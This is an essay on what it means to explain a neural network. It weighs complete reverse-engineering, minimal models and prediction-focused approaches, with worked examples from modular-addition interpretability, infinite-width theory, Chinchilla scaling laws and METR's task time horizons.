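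Reading the weights would not help either. Mistral Large 4, an October 2026 model from Mistral, has 1.05 trillion of them. A person reading one weight per second without sleep would need about 33,000 years to finish. At the same rate, a description a thousand times shorter would still take 33 years, and one a million times shorter would take about twelve days.

A complete description of a network has to use terms that people can understand and apply. It also needs a way to translate those terms back into weights and activations, so that others can check it, and it must cover everything the network does, to whatever accuracy the researcher has specified. The loan scorer's formula does all this in one line, with terms for income, savings and a telephone. A network with a million weights could compute the same scores, and anyone who found the formula inside it would have a complete description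 of it as a scorer.

Full reverse-engineering aims to find such descriptions. It is the most ambitious programme in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks work inside. Chris Olah, one of the field's founders, has compared it to reverse-engineering a compiled computer program. Programmers write code with named variables and comments, and a compiler turns this into machine instructions, removing most of the names. An engineer who has only the instructions can often work out what they do and write a readable version. The comparison is encouraging, but a network has no human-written original, so a readable version of manageable length may not exist.

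In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues studied a small network trained to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113. They found that it treats the numbers as positions around a circle, much like the hours on a clock. It turns each number into an angle, combines the two angles using the formulas for the sine and cosine of a sum, and favours the answer whose angle matches the result. It does this on several circles, each with the numbers spaced differently, and the right answer is the one that fits them all. A person who knows school trigonometry can follow this and predict the effect of removing one of the circles.

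Nobody has done the same for a large language model, and the methods researchers use to break such models into parts leave a measurable error. The size of the task also depends on the question. To explain why a language model answered "Paris" and not "Rome", a researcher may be able to ignore most of the network. But almost any weight used in the calculation could affect the exact probability of "Paris", so Craver and Kaplan's restriction would exclude very little from an explanation of that number.

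The people responsible for a network don't know in advance which questions about it will matter, which is a reason for researchers not to stick to the easier ones. An account of how the network answers questions about capital cities is little help if it later starts inventing legal cases. For high-stakes decisions, Cynthia Rudin recommends using only systems that people can interpret from the start. Without that restriction, a complete description would be the best preparation for questions that nobody has thought to ask. This is a good reason to want a complete description, but it doesn't show that anyone can produce one.

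### Describing the training instead

In *What Does It Mean to Understand a Neural Network?* (2019), Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording point out that fewer than a hundred lines of code can define a network and train it to recognise objects, but the trained network has millions of weights, which no one can take in. They suggest instead describing the network's architecture (the arrangement of its layers and connections), the data it learned from and its training objective. They conjecture that the same is true of brains, and that the rules by which brains develop and learn will be much easier to understand than the resulting wiring.

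Their proposal has several advantages. The architecture and the objective can be stated briefly, in terms engineers already use. They also explain things the weights do not, such as why networks trained separately on photographs tend to develop similar edge detectors.

But Lillicrap and Kording's proposal explains a network by its causal history rather than its internal workings. The *Mechanisms in Science* entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this distinction, which is Salmon's. A balloon's causal history explains its expansion by the fact that someone heated it, while its internal workings explain it by the gas molecules moving faster and pushing harder on the rubber. Similarly, the bank's past decisions might explain why its scorer gives so much credit for a steady income, but an applicant needs the formula to find out whether savings would count for more with an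 income than without one.

A hundred lines of code also do not fully describe a trained network. The weights depend on the training data, which for a language model may run to trillions of words, and on the random starting values. Two runs with the same code and data but different starting values produce different weights, and sometimes different behaviour on unusual inputs. Someone who knows only the architecture, the data and the objective cannot predict which of the two networks will make a given mistake.

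### Correcting a model piece by piece

Many philosophers think that McMullin's programme asks for too much. Tarja Knuuttila and Mary Morgan argued in 2019 that scientists usually start with simple models and build on them, rather than simplifying the full situation, so they cannot get back to it by reversing their steps. Angela Potochnik argues that scientists leave many idealisations in place permanently and put little effort into controlling their influence. Few models have been justified if justification requires that somebody has removed all their distortions.

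Luo and Chua accept that nobody can do this in physics, but they don't think anyone needs to. McMullin himself wrote of adding complexities back gradually, and Sommerfeld improved on Bohr's model while still treating the proton as having no parts. Luo and Chua think a modeller justifies an idealised model by showing that it is close enough, for the purpose at hand, to something more realistic, which may have idealisations of its own. They describe three ways to show this.

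The first, intra-model de-idealisation, compares the model with others in the same family by varying a number. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates the pressure P, volume V and temperature T of n moles of gas, where R is a constant. It assumes that molecules take up no room and do not attract each other. Johannes van der Waals's equation corrects both assumptions:

(P + an²/V²)(V − nb) = nRT.

Here a measures the attraction between molecules and b the space they take up, and setting both to zero gives back the ideal law. For one mole of carbon dioxide at 300 kelvin in a 25-litre container, the ideal law gives a pressure about 0.4 per cent higher than van der Waals's equation does. In a half-litre container the difference is about 25 per cent. The comparison shows where the simpler law is safe to use, even though van der Waals's equation is also only approximate.

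A researcher can do something similar with an account of a network that leaves out some of its units. They multiply the output of those units by a number t and raise t from 0, where the units contribute nothing, to 1, where the network is intact. If the behaviour under study hardly changes as t rises, leaving them out was justified for that purpose. A theorist who assumes infinitely wide layers can likewise train networks of increasing width and see how fast the theory's error shrinks. Luo and Chua warn that the method fails when modelling assumptions are too entangled to vary separately. It can also mislead in networks, because intermediate values of t may produce activations that the intact network never has.

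Inter-model de-idealisation applies when no single number connects the idealised model to a better one. Early models of black holes assumed perfect symmetry, and physicists long suspected that the singularities in them, where gravity becomes infinitely strong, were products of that assumption. In 1965 Roger Penrose proved that singularities arise without it, provided gravity is strong enough to trap light within some region. Mathematicians later showed that such regions can form under fairly general conditions. Each step used different mathematics and relied on fewer special assumptions.

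For a network, this would mean finding the same intermediate step by methods that simplify in different ways. One researcher might find it by changing activations and watching the output, and another by working directly from the weights. Their agreement is stronger evidence if the second method avoids the first one's assumptions, since two methods that share a mistake can both find a step that isn't there. Luo and Chua also allow comparisons across domains, such as arguing that gravitational waves carry energy because they behave like electromagnetic waves, which do. They require the similarity to have a physical meaning, so similar equations aren't enough. By the same standard, a circuit found in a small network supports a claim about a large one only if the matching components perform the same function in both.

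Measurement de-idealisation repeatedly compares a model's predictions with measurements as the model improves. Luo and Chua stress that the pattern in the errors can show what to correct. Isaac Newton's theory, in a first approximation, gave only about half the observed rate at which the moon's orbit rotates. In the eighteenth century, Alexis Clairaut took the calculation one step further and recovered the rest. A single comparison is much weaker evidence. In 1964 the Ising model, a very simple model of a magnet, gave 5.2 for a quantity measured at about 4.2 in experiments on fluids, while older theories gave 3. Luo and Chua count this in the Ising model's favour, but its error of 1.0 was not much smaller than the older theories' error of 1.2. The later history is more persuasive, because the gap narrowed as physicists refined both the model and the experiments.

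The loan scorer shows how informative errors can be. Subtract the additive model's scores from the real ones, and the difference is +0.25 for applicants who have both income and savings or neither, and −0.25 for those who have only one. Random error would not look like this. The pattern shows that the effect of savings depends on income, and the expression 0.25 − 0.5a − 0.5b + ab reproduces it exactly. Adding this to the additive model gives

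3a + b + 0.2c + ab,

which is the scorer's own formula.

McMullin distrusted corrections justified only by making the numbers come out right. His worry applies with some force to networks, because a researcher can make any account of a network exact by adding a term equal to its error. Luo and Chua answer that a correction earns support when it keeps working in new settings. A term that only records past errors fails this test because it predicts nothing new, but the interaction between income and savings would pass if it also predicted what happens when someone edits the scorer.

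This sort of checking is much easier with networks than in physics. Luo and Chua argue for relaxing the requirement on the grounds that physicists never have a full description of the world to compare their models with. Researchers who have a network's weights do have a full description of the network, even if they cannot understand it. They can run it on as many inputs as their computing resources allow and measure its intermediate activations as precisely as its output, so they can distinguish the scorer's formula from the stored list of scores.

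## The case for keeping only what the explanation needs

Minimalists and defenders of completeness agree that somebody has to study friction before a physicist can safely ignore it. But once a study has shown that a detail makes no difference to the behaviour in question, minimalists leave it out for good and regard the shorter model as the better explanation. Michael Strevens thinks such a model explains because it describes only the causes that matter. Robert Batterman and Collin Rice think some very sparse models explain without describing the causes at all.

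### The removal test

Strevens (2011), in *Depth*, asks two things of an explanation. It should contain enough causal information to imply that the event happens, or at least that it is very likely, and it should otherwise be as abstract as possible. To find such an explanation, one starts with a detailed causal model and takes things out. Suppose that a ball breaks a window, and that the model consists of four premises:

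- The ball had a mass of 0.16 kilograms.
- It hit the pane at 20 metres per second.
- It was spinning.
- The pane breaks if a ball hits it with at least 10 joules of energy.

The ball's energy was half its mass times the square of its speed, or 32 joules, so the premises imply that the pane broke. The derivation also has to run from cause to effect, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. Someone who found the broken glass could infer that something had hit it, but the broken glass would not explain the impact.

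Taking out the spin leaves the implication intact, so the spin made no difference to whether the window broke, though it may have affected where the pieces landed. Taking out the speed breaks the implication, so the speed has to stay. But 20 metres per second is more than the explanation needs. "At least 11.2 metres per second" is a weaker premise, and it still gives a ball of this mass 10 joules. The modeller keeps removing and weakening premises until any further change would break the implication, which leaves only the difference-makers.

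Weakening has to stop somewhere, because "either a ball or a sonic boom hit the pane hard enough" is weaker still and also implies that the pane broke. Strevens rules this out by requiring cohesion, which means that the different ways a premise could be true must be close neighbours in fundamental physics. A ball at 12 metres per second is a close neighbour of a ball at 13, but a sonic boom is not. Hall, in *Comments on Michael Strevens's Depth*, praises the book but criticises cohesion and the idea of causal implication.

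Cohesion looks too strict for much of science, which often groups together physically very different things. Strevens answers that an explanation can take some parts of a system for granted. For example, someone explaining a nerve impulse can assume that the channels in the membrane open and close at certain rates without saying how. The cohesion requirement then does not apply to the channels. Strevens accepts that filling in the missing part would deepen the explanation.

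### Boyle's law

According to Boyle's law, squeezing a gas into half the space at a constant temperature doubles its pressure. The textbook derivation follows a single molecule of mass m in a box of length L. The molecule hits the right-hand wall at speed v, bounces back, and so gives the wall a push of 2mv. It returns after a time of 2L/v. Its average force on the wall is the push divided by the time, which is mv²/L. Adding up the forces from N molecules and dividing by the area of the wall gives the pressure,

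P = Nm⟨v²⟩/V,

where V is the volume of the box and ⟨v²⟩ is the average of v² over all the molecules. The temperature fixes this average, so P times V stays the same when the volume changes.

The return time of 2L/v is correct only if the molecule crosses the box and comes back without hitting another molecule. That condition fails in ordinary air, where a molecule travels only about 70 nanometres between collisions, so it would collide well over a million times while crossing a ten-centimetre box.

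Collisions between molecules make almost no difference to the pressure of a thin gas because they transfer momentum without changing the total. When two identical molecules collide head-on, they swap velocities, so each continues along the other's path. If we apply the removal test to a full causal model of the gas, we can take out these collisions and still derive Boyle's law, but we must keep the molecules' impacts on the wall and the link between their speed and the temperature.

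The explanation that survives the test does not mention collisions. The textbook version adds the assumption that there are none. Strevens's reasons for adding it are that it keeps things simple and draws attention to the fact that collisions don't matter here, which a student might not expect.

Collisions do matter to other questions. If someone injected a burst of hot gas into the box, the molecules would need to collide, with each other or with the walls, to settle at a common temperature. The derivation of Boyle's law assumes a settled temperature. It doesn't show that collisions are unimportant in gases generally, because they strongly affect how gases mix and conduct heat.

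### Whether the false assumption adds anything

Sullivan and Khalifa (2019), in *Idealizations and Understanding*, argue that the false assumption is only a convenience, because a more accurate derivation shows the same thing. If we let the molecules interact, statistical mechanics gives the virial expansion

PV/NkT = 1 + B/V + C/V² + D/V³ + …

Here T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. B comes from interactions between pairs of molecules, C from interactions among groups of three, and so on. With the temperature and amount of gas fixed, the right-hand side approaches 1 as the volume grows, which leaves Boyle's law.

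In the earlier example of carbon dioxide in a 25-litre container, the B term accounts for nearly all of the ideal law's 0.4 per cent error. In a 250-litre container, the B term falls to about 0.04 per cent. The C term is below a thousandth of one per cent even at 25 litres. The expansion therefore shows that molecular interactions hardly matter in a thin gas, without assuming that the molecules never interact. It also shows when the interactions begin to matter, which the false assumption does not.

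Sullivan and Khalifa add that the assumption is good only insofar as it agrees with the accurate derivation. If the interaction terms had not shrunk, students relying on the assumption would have concluded that something important was irrelevant.

A defender of the false assumption might reply that without it, scientists would have been less likely to notice that interactions don't matter. Sullivan and Khalifa think this doesn't show that the assumption helps us understand gases. They imagine people who realise that Einstein's IQ is irrelevant to gases only after accepting that gas particles are conscious beings who have banished Einstein. The belief about the particles leads these people to a truth, but we would not want to say that it helps them understand gases.

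Strevens can accept nearly all of this. On his account the explanation consists of the difference-makers, which the derivation describes correctly. Denying that collisions occur is a way to communicate a result that somebody has to establish by other means. Sullivan and Khalifa's argument counts against giving the falsehood any value of its own, but not against leaving the collisions out. The virial expansion even supports leaving them out, since it shows how little they contribute.

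Jebeile and Kennedy (2015), in *Explaining with Models*, suggest that idealisations can also provide a comparison that helps scientists identify which parts of a model explain. Sullivan and Khalifa discuss a similar proposal with an example from economics. Franco Modigliani and Merton Miller proved that in a perfect market, with no taxes and equally informed investors, a firm's value does not depend on how much of its funding is debt. In real markets it does, so economists look for the cause among the assumptions that those markets violate.

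Sullivan and Khalifa reply that economists can learn from statistics on real firms that debt matters. That reply is incomplete, because economists can also use the theorem to work out where to look. If debt affects a firm's value, at least one of the theorem's assumptions must be false. But this inference relies on the theorem, which is true, and doesn't require anyone to claim that markets are perfect, so Sullivan and Khalifa's main conclusion still holds.

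They also distinguish understanding a model from understanding what it represents. A model may be very hard to read and still be just as good an account of the world. They grant that scientists may get understanding only from models they can read, but deny that this makes readability valuable as a kind of knowledge. A copy of a neural network is an accurate model that nobody can read, so researchers who want to know which steps the network's output depends on have to leave some of the detail out.

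### How a small network adds

Neel Nanda and colleagues did this with their addition network, which adds two numbers from 0 to 112 and gives the remainder when the sum is divided by 113. It was a one-layer transformer, a small version of the type of network behind current language models. They trained it on about 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums, and it learned to do the rest almost perfectly.

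On each of its circles, the network places the number a at the angle wa, where w is 2πk/113 and k is a whole number that sets how far apart neighbouring numbers lie. It combines the angles of the two numbers with identities such as

cos w(a + b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb.

It then gives each possible answer c a score proportional to cos w(a + b − c). The cosine is largest, at 1, when c is the right answer.

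The network they studied most closely did this for five values of k: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A single circle would be risky because some wrong answers score almost as well as the right one. With k = 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 is 112/113 of the way round the circle from the right one and scores 0.998. With k = 35, the same answer is nearly opposite the right one and scores −0.99. The wrong answer's two scores add up to about 0.01, while the right answer's add up to 2.

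Nanda and colleagues tested this account by removing each of the five frequencies in turn from the network's output scores, and each time the error rose sharply. When they kept those five and removed everything else, the error fell by about 70 per cent. They also replaced the activations of 433 of the 512 units in the middle layer with simple trigonometric formulas, which raised the error by only about 3 per cent.

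This is close to what Strevens asks for. The researchers found what the behaviour depends on and showed that the behaviour continues without the rest. Error fell, so the discarded part was making the network slightly worse at addition. As with the loan scorer, a researcher who wanted the exact scores would have to restore the discarded part.

The five circles also show a problem with the removal test. If the arithmetic were exact, any one circle would be enough to pick out the right answer, even if by a tiny margin. A researcher who removed circles one at a time, and checked only that the right answer still came first, could therefore discard any four, and the order of removal would determine which one was left. Similarly, if two balls hit a window together and either would have broken it alone, either ball could be removed from the explanation, but not both.

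The *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of *Depth* describes Strevens's procedure as extracting difference-makers from any true causal model of the event. One can therefore run the procedure from several starting points and count every circle that survives at least once. Another solution is to require the right answer to outscore the alternatives by a comfortable margin, which takes several circles.

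### Other ways to add

Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) that similar networks can use a different method. They called Nanda's algorithm the Clock and the new one the Pizza. A Pizza network takes the point halfway between the two numbers on the circle. On a clock face, for example, 3 and 5 add up to 8, and their halfway point is in the direction of 4. The numbers 9 and 11 also add up to 8 on a clock, and their halfway point is in the direction of 10, directly opposite 4. Every pair that adds up to 8 has its halfway point on the line from 4 to 10, so the network can get the answer from that line.

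The method fails for 1 and 7, which also add up to 8, because they are opposite each other on the clock. Their halfway point is the centre, which lies on every line. A Pizza network's confidence in its answer is therefore lower when the two numbers are nearly opposite on one of its circles, and the answer then depends on the other circles. The Clock does not have this weakness. Zhong and colleagues used this difference to tell the two algorithms apart, and found that small changes to a network's design or starting weights could switch it from one to the other. They also found that some networks ran several algorithms at once.

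Later researchers have questioned how different these methods are. Gavin McCracken and colleagues argued in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) that the known solutions are versions of a single procedure, in which each circle narrows the answer down to a scattered set of candidates and only the right answer belongs to all the sets. Gabriela Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues compared hundreds of trained networks in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (2025) and concluded that the designs associated with the Clock and the Pizza learn equivalent representations. Jianliang He and colleagues studied a simpler type of network with two layers in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026). They showed that each unit gives a noisy signal and that the noise cancels when the network adds the signals, much as in a majority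 vote.

The dispute is partly about how finely to describe the algorithm. The procedure the networks share is enough to explain why a network gets the sum right. But to explain why a network is less confident when the two numbers lie on opposite sides of a circle, a researcher has to know that it averages them. Strevens would also have to decide whether multiplying cosines and averaging points are similar enough to count as one cause. His standard of similarity comes from physics, and it is not obvious how to apply it to algorithms.

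The later results weaken Nanda's experiment as evidence about other networks that give the same answers, even ones trained on the same sums. It is still good evidence about the network he and his colleagues analysed.

### Models that do not depict the causes

Physicists sometimes want to explain why very different systems behave alike, and describing one system's causes may not help much. Batterman and Rice's *Minimal Model Explanations* (2014) is about such cases. Its main example is the lattice gas automaton, a model of a fluid in which each particle moves along a hexagonal grid in one of six directions. At each step the particles move to the next junction, and if the momenta of the particles meeting there cancel out, the particles turn by 60 degrees.

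When physicists average over many particles, the grid model reproduces the way a fluid flows through a pipe, fastest in the middle and slowing towards the walls along a parabola, even though no real fluid has a grid inside it. Batterman and Rice think the model explains this pattern because the details that separate it from water don't affect the pattern. To show this, physicists use a mathematical procedure called renormalisation, in which they replace small blocks of the system with their averages, then repeatedly do the same to the result. This removes many of the differences between systems, and those that end up at the same point belong to one universality class.

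A simpler case shows how details can disappear. Ink spreads through still water because water molecules knock its particles about. One model moves each particle left or right by the toss of a coin, while another rolls a die to set the direction and length of each step. Excess kurtosis, a measure of how far a distribution's shape departs from a bell curve, is 0 for a bell curve, −2 for the coin and about −1.27 for the die.

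If we combine the steps in pairs and divide each sum by √2, the typical step stays the same size and the excess kurtosis halves. After ten rounds, each combined step contains 1,024 of the original ones, and the excess kurtosis is about −0.002 for the coin and −0.001 for the die. Both models now give almost exactly the same bell curve, and so would a realistic model of the molecules' knocks. The coin model therefore predicts the shape of the stain even though nothing in the water resembles a coin.

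Lange's *On "Minimal Model Explanations"* (2015) makes three objections, one of which is that being in the same class is a symmetrical relation. If it explains why the ink behaves like the coins, it also explains why the coins behave like the ink, yet scientists do not explain a simple model by the behaviour of a messy real system. McKenna's *Marc Lange on Minimal Model Explanations* (2021) answers that neither system explains the other. The pattern they share is what needs explaining, and the averaging procedure explains it. This is a good answer, but it means that the explanation is the argument that the details do not affect the pattern, and that the coin model explains nothing by itself.

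Lange also argues that belonging to the same class is a feature the model shares with its target. Batterman and Rice's view would then be a version of the view they reject, that a model explains by sharing the right features with its target. The objection seems correct for the ink. The steps lead to a bell curve only if they are roughly independent and very long steps are rare enough, so this must be true of both the coins and the ink particles. Particles that always repeated their last step, for example, would not produce a bell curve.

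The two versions of minimalism are closer than they first appear. Strevens could start with the real molecules and weaken the premises until only the independence and limited size of the steps were left, if he did not also require cohesion. A tossed coin and a jostled particle are too dissimilar in their fundamental physics to meet that requirement. Batterman and Rice do not impose it, which looks like an advantage for explaining a pattern shared by such different systems.

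Batterman and Rice think a common-features account leaves three questions unanswered: why the shared features are necessary for the pattern, why the other details are irrelevant, and why such different systems have those features in common. Lange's remaining objection is that an explanation isn't incomplete just because it raises a further question. McKenna replies that without the answers, we could not tell whether the resemblance between the model and the fluid was a coincidence. That is a reason to want the answers before trusting the model, but it doesn't show that every explanation has to include them.

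Povich's *Minimal Models and the Generalized Ontic Conception of Scientific Explanation* (2018) argues that renormalisation alone is not enough to answer the three questions. The ink example suggests why, since averaging shows that independent steps lead to a bell curve, but only the physics of water can show that an ink particle's successive movements are nearly independent.

### When the limit is infinite

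Rice (2018), in *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality*, thinks the causal version fails for models of boiling and freezing. These models represent a change of state as an abrupt break in a mathematical function, but the function is smooth for any finite number of particles. Physicists therefore need an infinite number to derive the behaviour, and cannot be using it just to point out that the size of the system doesn't matter. In *Models Don't Decompose That Way*, Rice goes further and denies that such models divide into accurate and inaccurate parts.

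His argument is strong against the idea that what modellers distort is always irrelevant, but weaker as support for the claim that the infinite model describes nothing real. A litre of water contains about 3 × 10²⁵ molecules. With that many, a smooth curve can be so steep that no instrument could tell it from a break, and the infinite model describes that steepness very well.

Strevens (2017), in *The Structure of Asymptotic Idealization*, accepts that theories of idealisation need an addition to handle infinite limits, and proposes one using examples from population genetics. Geneticists often assume an infinite population to remove genetic drift, the random change in how common a gene is. If half the gene copies in a population are of one type, the typical random change in that share over a generation is about 5 percentage points with 50 individuals, half a point with 5,000, and zero in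 an infinite population. The assumption is harmless for a large population if the limit preserves whatever the geneticist wants to explain. For neural networks, whether the limit preserves what the theorist wants to explain depends on how the theorist takes it.

### Infinitely wide networks

The width of a network is the number of units in a layer. Theorists let the width go to infinity because the random starting weights then average out, and they can write equations for what training does. But as a layer gets wider, the next layer adds up more numbers, so theorists have to keep the sum from growing without limit, which they can do in more than one way.

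A small example shows why the choice matters. A network has one input, fixed at 1, and n units. Each unit multiplies the input by one weight, u, and then by a second, v. Each weight starts at random as 1 or −1. The network's output is the sum of the products uv, multiplied by a scaling factor. This output is 1 too low, and the training program takes one step to reduce the loss, which is half the squared error.

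With a scaling factor of 1/√n and a step size of 0.25, the program changes each weight by 0.25/√n. With a scaling factor of 1/n, the program needs a step size of 0.25n to move the output by the same amount, and it changes each weight by 0.25.

| Number of units | Change in output, either scaling | Change in each weight, 1/√n scaling | Change in each weight, 1/n scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.5 | 0.025 | 0.25 |
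| 10,000 | about 0.5 | 0.0025 | 0.25 |
| 1,000,000 | about 0.5 | 0.00025 | 0.25 |

Both networks learn equally fast. With the 1/√n scaling, the units in an infinitely wide network don't change, and the output changes because infinitely many infinitesimal adjustments add up. With the 1/n scaling, the units still change however wide the network is.

Arthur Jacot, Franck Gabriel and Clément Hongler worked out the 1/√n limit for deep networks in *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018). The kernel is a formula that measures how similar two inputs are by how much training on one changes the output for the other. In the limit, the kernel stays fixed throughout training, so a theorist can calculate the trained network's predictions from the kernel and the training examples. This is the sort of argument Batterman and Rice ask for, since it proves that the individual starting weights don't matter.

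It also removes feature learning, the process by which the units come to respond to useful properties of the input. Real networks rely on this process. In *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* (2019), Sanjeev Arora and colleagues tested the kernel on a standard set of small photographs. It classified about 77 per cent of them correctly, roughly six percentage points below an ordinary network of the same design.

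The loss matters more for modular addition. In *Why Do You Grok?* (2024), Mohamad Amin Mohamadi and colleagues proved that while a network stays close to its kernel approximation, it cannot generalise well unless it has seen a fixed fraction of all possible sums, however large the numbers get. Networks that leave this regime can generalise from far fewer examples. Assuming the kernel limit therefore leaves out the process that produces the circles.

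In *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (2021), Greg Yang and Edward Hu described a limit that preserves feature learning and extends the 1/n scaling to deep networks. They proved that, within a broad family of scalings, every limit in which training is stable and has some effect either learns features or reduces to a fixed kernel, but not both. They illustrated this with Word2Vec, a method that represents words as points based on the words that appear near them. In their limit, the names of American cities and states form separate groups, as they do in a network of ordinary width, whereas in the kernel limit the points stay at their random starting positions.

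"Infinitely wide" therefore names more than one idealisation, because the result depends on how one takes the limit, as with Norton's lengthened sphere. By the removal test, a theorist may use the kernel limit only for behaviour that doesn't depend on changes in the units, and someone has to check this for each behaviour.

The feature-learning limit has some practical evidence behind it. In *Tensor Programs V* (2022), Yang, Hu and colleagues used it to tune training settings, such as the step size, on a network with 40 million weights and transfer them to one with 6.7 billion. The larger network outperformed the published results for a GPT-3 model of the same size, and the tuning took only 7 per cent as much computation as the training.

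Nikhil Vyas and colleagues compared networks of different widths in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths at Realistic Scales* (2023). On an easy image task, wide networks made nearly the same predictions throughout training. On language and harder images, they agreed early on but the narrower ones fell behind later, so for these tasks the infinite-width limit is a better guide to the start of training than to the end.

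Some theorists now expect results like these to add up to a general theory. *Applications of Statistical Field Theory in Deep Learning* (2025), by Zohar Ringel and colleagues, reviews one approach that borrows methods physicists developed for systems with very many interacting parts. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), Jamie Simon, Daniel Kunin and colleagues include solvable simplified settings and tractable limits among five lines of work that they think are converging on such a theory, which they call learning mechanics. They want it to predict broad properties of training and trained networks, and expect it to complement mechanistic interpretability.

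The addition network suggests that a general theory and a description of one particular network might serve different purposes. This network used five of the 56 available frequencies, and one with different starting weights would probably have used others. A theory that averages over the starting weights could explain why such networks form circles and roughly how many they need, but not why this one used frequencies 14 and 35. Anyone who wanted to edit the network would need to know which frequencies it used.

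## The case for prediction over mechanism

Most people who rely on a learned system want to know what it will do and never edit it. Suppose a software company can give a two-hour job to an engineer or let an AI system try it first. An engineer needs 20 minutes to check the system's work, and the company saves two hours if the work is good. If the system costs almost nothing to run, the company should let it try whenever its chance of success is above one in six. A true account of how the system writes code would help only if it improved the company's estimate of that chance.

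The output ideal, which requires only accurate and precise predictions, suits this company well. Two models that give the same probabilities for every outcome of every option lead to the same decision, even if their internal structures differ greatly. Predictions are also easier to check than mechanisms. A tester without access to the weights can record whether the system finished the job, whereas someone checking a circuit needs them and has to judge what its components do.

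The statistician Leo Breiman made a more general argument in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001). He complained that most of his colleagues assumed a formula for how nature had produced their data, fitted it, and drew conclusions about nature from the fitted formula. Those conclusions are about the formula, and if it predicts new cases badly, there is little reason to believe them. Breiman wanted statisticians to put predictive accuracy first, even when nobody could interpret the most accurate method.

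People who hold the output ideal can still value explanation. Weisberg points out that prediction and explanation may call for different models, so a scientist can use one model to forecast and another to explain. A weather forecaster, for example, can predict tomorrow's rainfall by combining large simulations and explain the rain with a sketch of warm air rising over cold.

### Forecasting a network before anyone trains it

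A company can usually afford to train a very large language model only once, so it has to choose the size of the network and the amount of text beforehand. To guide that choice, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models with between 70 million and 16 billion weights and fitted a scaling law to the results:

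L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. L is the loss, which measures how badly the network predicts the next token. It is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave to the token that came next. The other five symbols are constants that the researchers fitted. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and text, since even a perfect predictor can't be sure what a writer will put next. A/N^α is the extra loss from having a limited number of weights, and B/D^β is the extra loss from limited training. The exponents α and β determine how quickly these two terms shrink.

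*Exploring Graph Representations of Logical Forms for Language Modeling* (2025) lists the 2022 constants as E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. We can use them to compare Gopher, an existing system, with a smaller network that would take about as much computation to train on more text.

| | Weights | Tokens | A/N^α | B/D^β | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
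| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |

Gopher was too big for the amount of text it had learned from. A smaller network trained on more text would have a only slightly lower loss, with the typical probability given to the correct token rising from about 13.6 to 14.4 per cent. Hoffmann and colleagues then trained this network, Chinchilla, which was smaller than Gopher but had over four times as many weights as any network in their fit. It beat Gopher across a large range of tests. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, it scored 67.5 per cent, more than seven points above Gopher.

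Hoffmann and colleagues gave a rough reason for each term, but a company can use the formula without accepting the reasons. The formula is also an idealisation. It adds the size and data terms, so doubling the text from 300 to 600 billion tokens cuts the predicted loss by 0.044 for a network of any size, much as savings added the same number of points for every applicant in the additive model of the loan scorer. The formula may also describe unusually good training. *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* (2026) still uses this form but fits it only to the best run found for each combination of size and data, so an engineer who chooses the other settings carelessly should expect a higher loss.

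*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed the data from the graphs that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022 and found that the reported formula did not fit. The reported margins of error were so narrow that they would have required more than 600,000 training runs, and Hoffmann and colleagues had probably done fewer than 500. Their fitting program had stopped too early, and they had rounded the constants too much. Any β between 0.275 and 0.285 rounds to 0.28, but across that range the data term for Chinchilla falls from 0.188 to 0.142, a gap nearly as large as the predicted difference between Chinchilla and Gopher.

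The practical advice held up better than the constants. Hoffmann and colleagues had also estimated the best allocation by two other methods, and all three methods led them to recommend increasing network size and training data in roughly equal proportion. The refit by Besiroglu and colleagues agreed with the other two methods. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) perturbed the original analysis and concluded that its guidance was robust. In *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026), Czech and colleagues reported systematic biases in one of the other two methods, which makes the agreement somewhat less reassuring. Still, a company choosing the size of a network needs the recommendation to be right, and the recommendation can be right even if some of the constants are wrong.

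### One ability, one difficulty

Loss says little about whether a system could do the software company's two-hour job. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, has a model that bears on this more directly. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed skilled people on most of a suite of 170 tasks, which ranged from picking out a file in a few seconds to projects of many hours. They then had AI systems attempt each task about eight times, and modelled a system's chance of success as

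p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time a skilled person needs, and h and β are fitted separately for each system. When t equals h the chance is one half, so h is the system's 50% time horizon. The slope β, which has nothing to do with the β in the scaling law, determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Plotted against the logarithm of t, the formula gives a logistic curve, which is shaped like a stretched S. The model therefore reduces each system's ability to one number, apart from the slope, and each task's difficulty to another. Exam designers use similar models, but they estimate the difficulty of a question from the answers, whereas METR takes it from human working time.

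As METR (2026) clarified in January, the horizon measures the human labour in a task, and a system may finish much faster or slower than a person would. Newspapers often misreport it as the time for which a system can work alone.

In December 2025 METR announced that Claude Opus 4.5, a system made by Anthropic, had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes on the original suite. Its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported. These two figures determine the slope. At 80 per cent, (27/289)^β must equal 1/4, so

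β = ln 4 / ln(289/27) ≈ 0.58.

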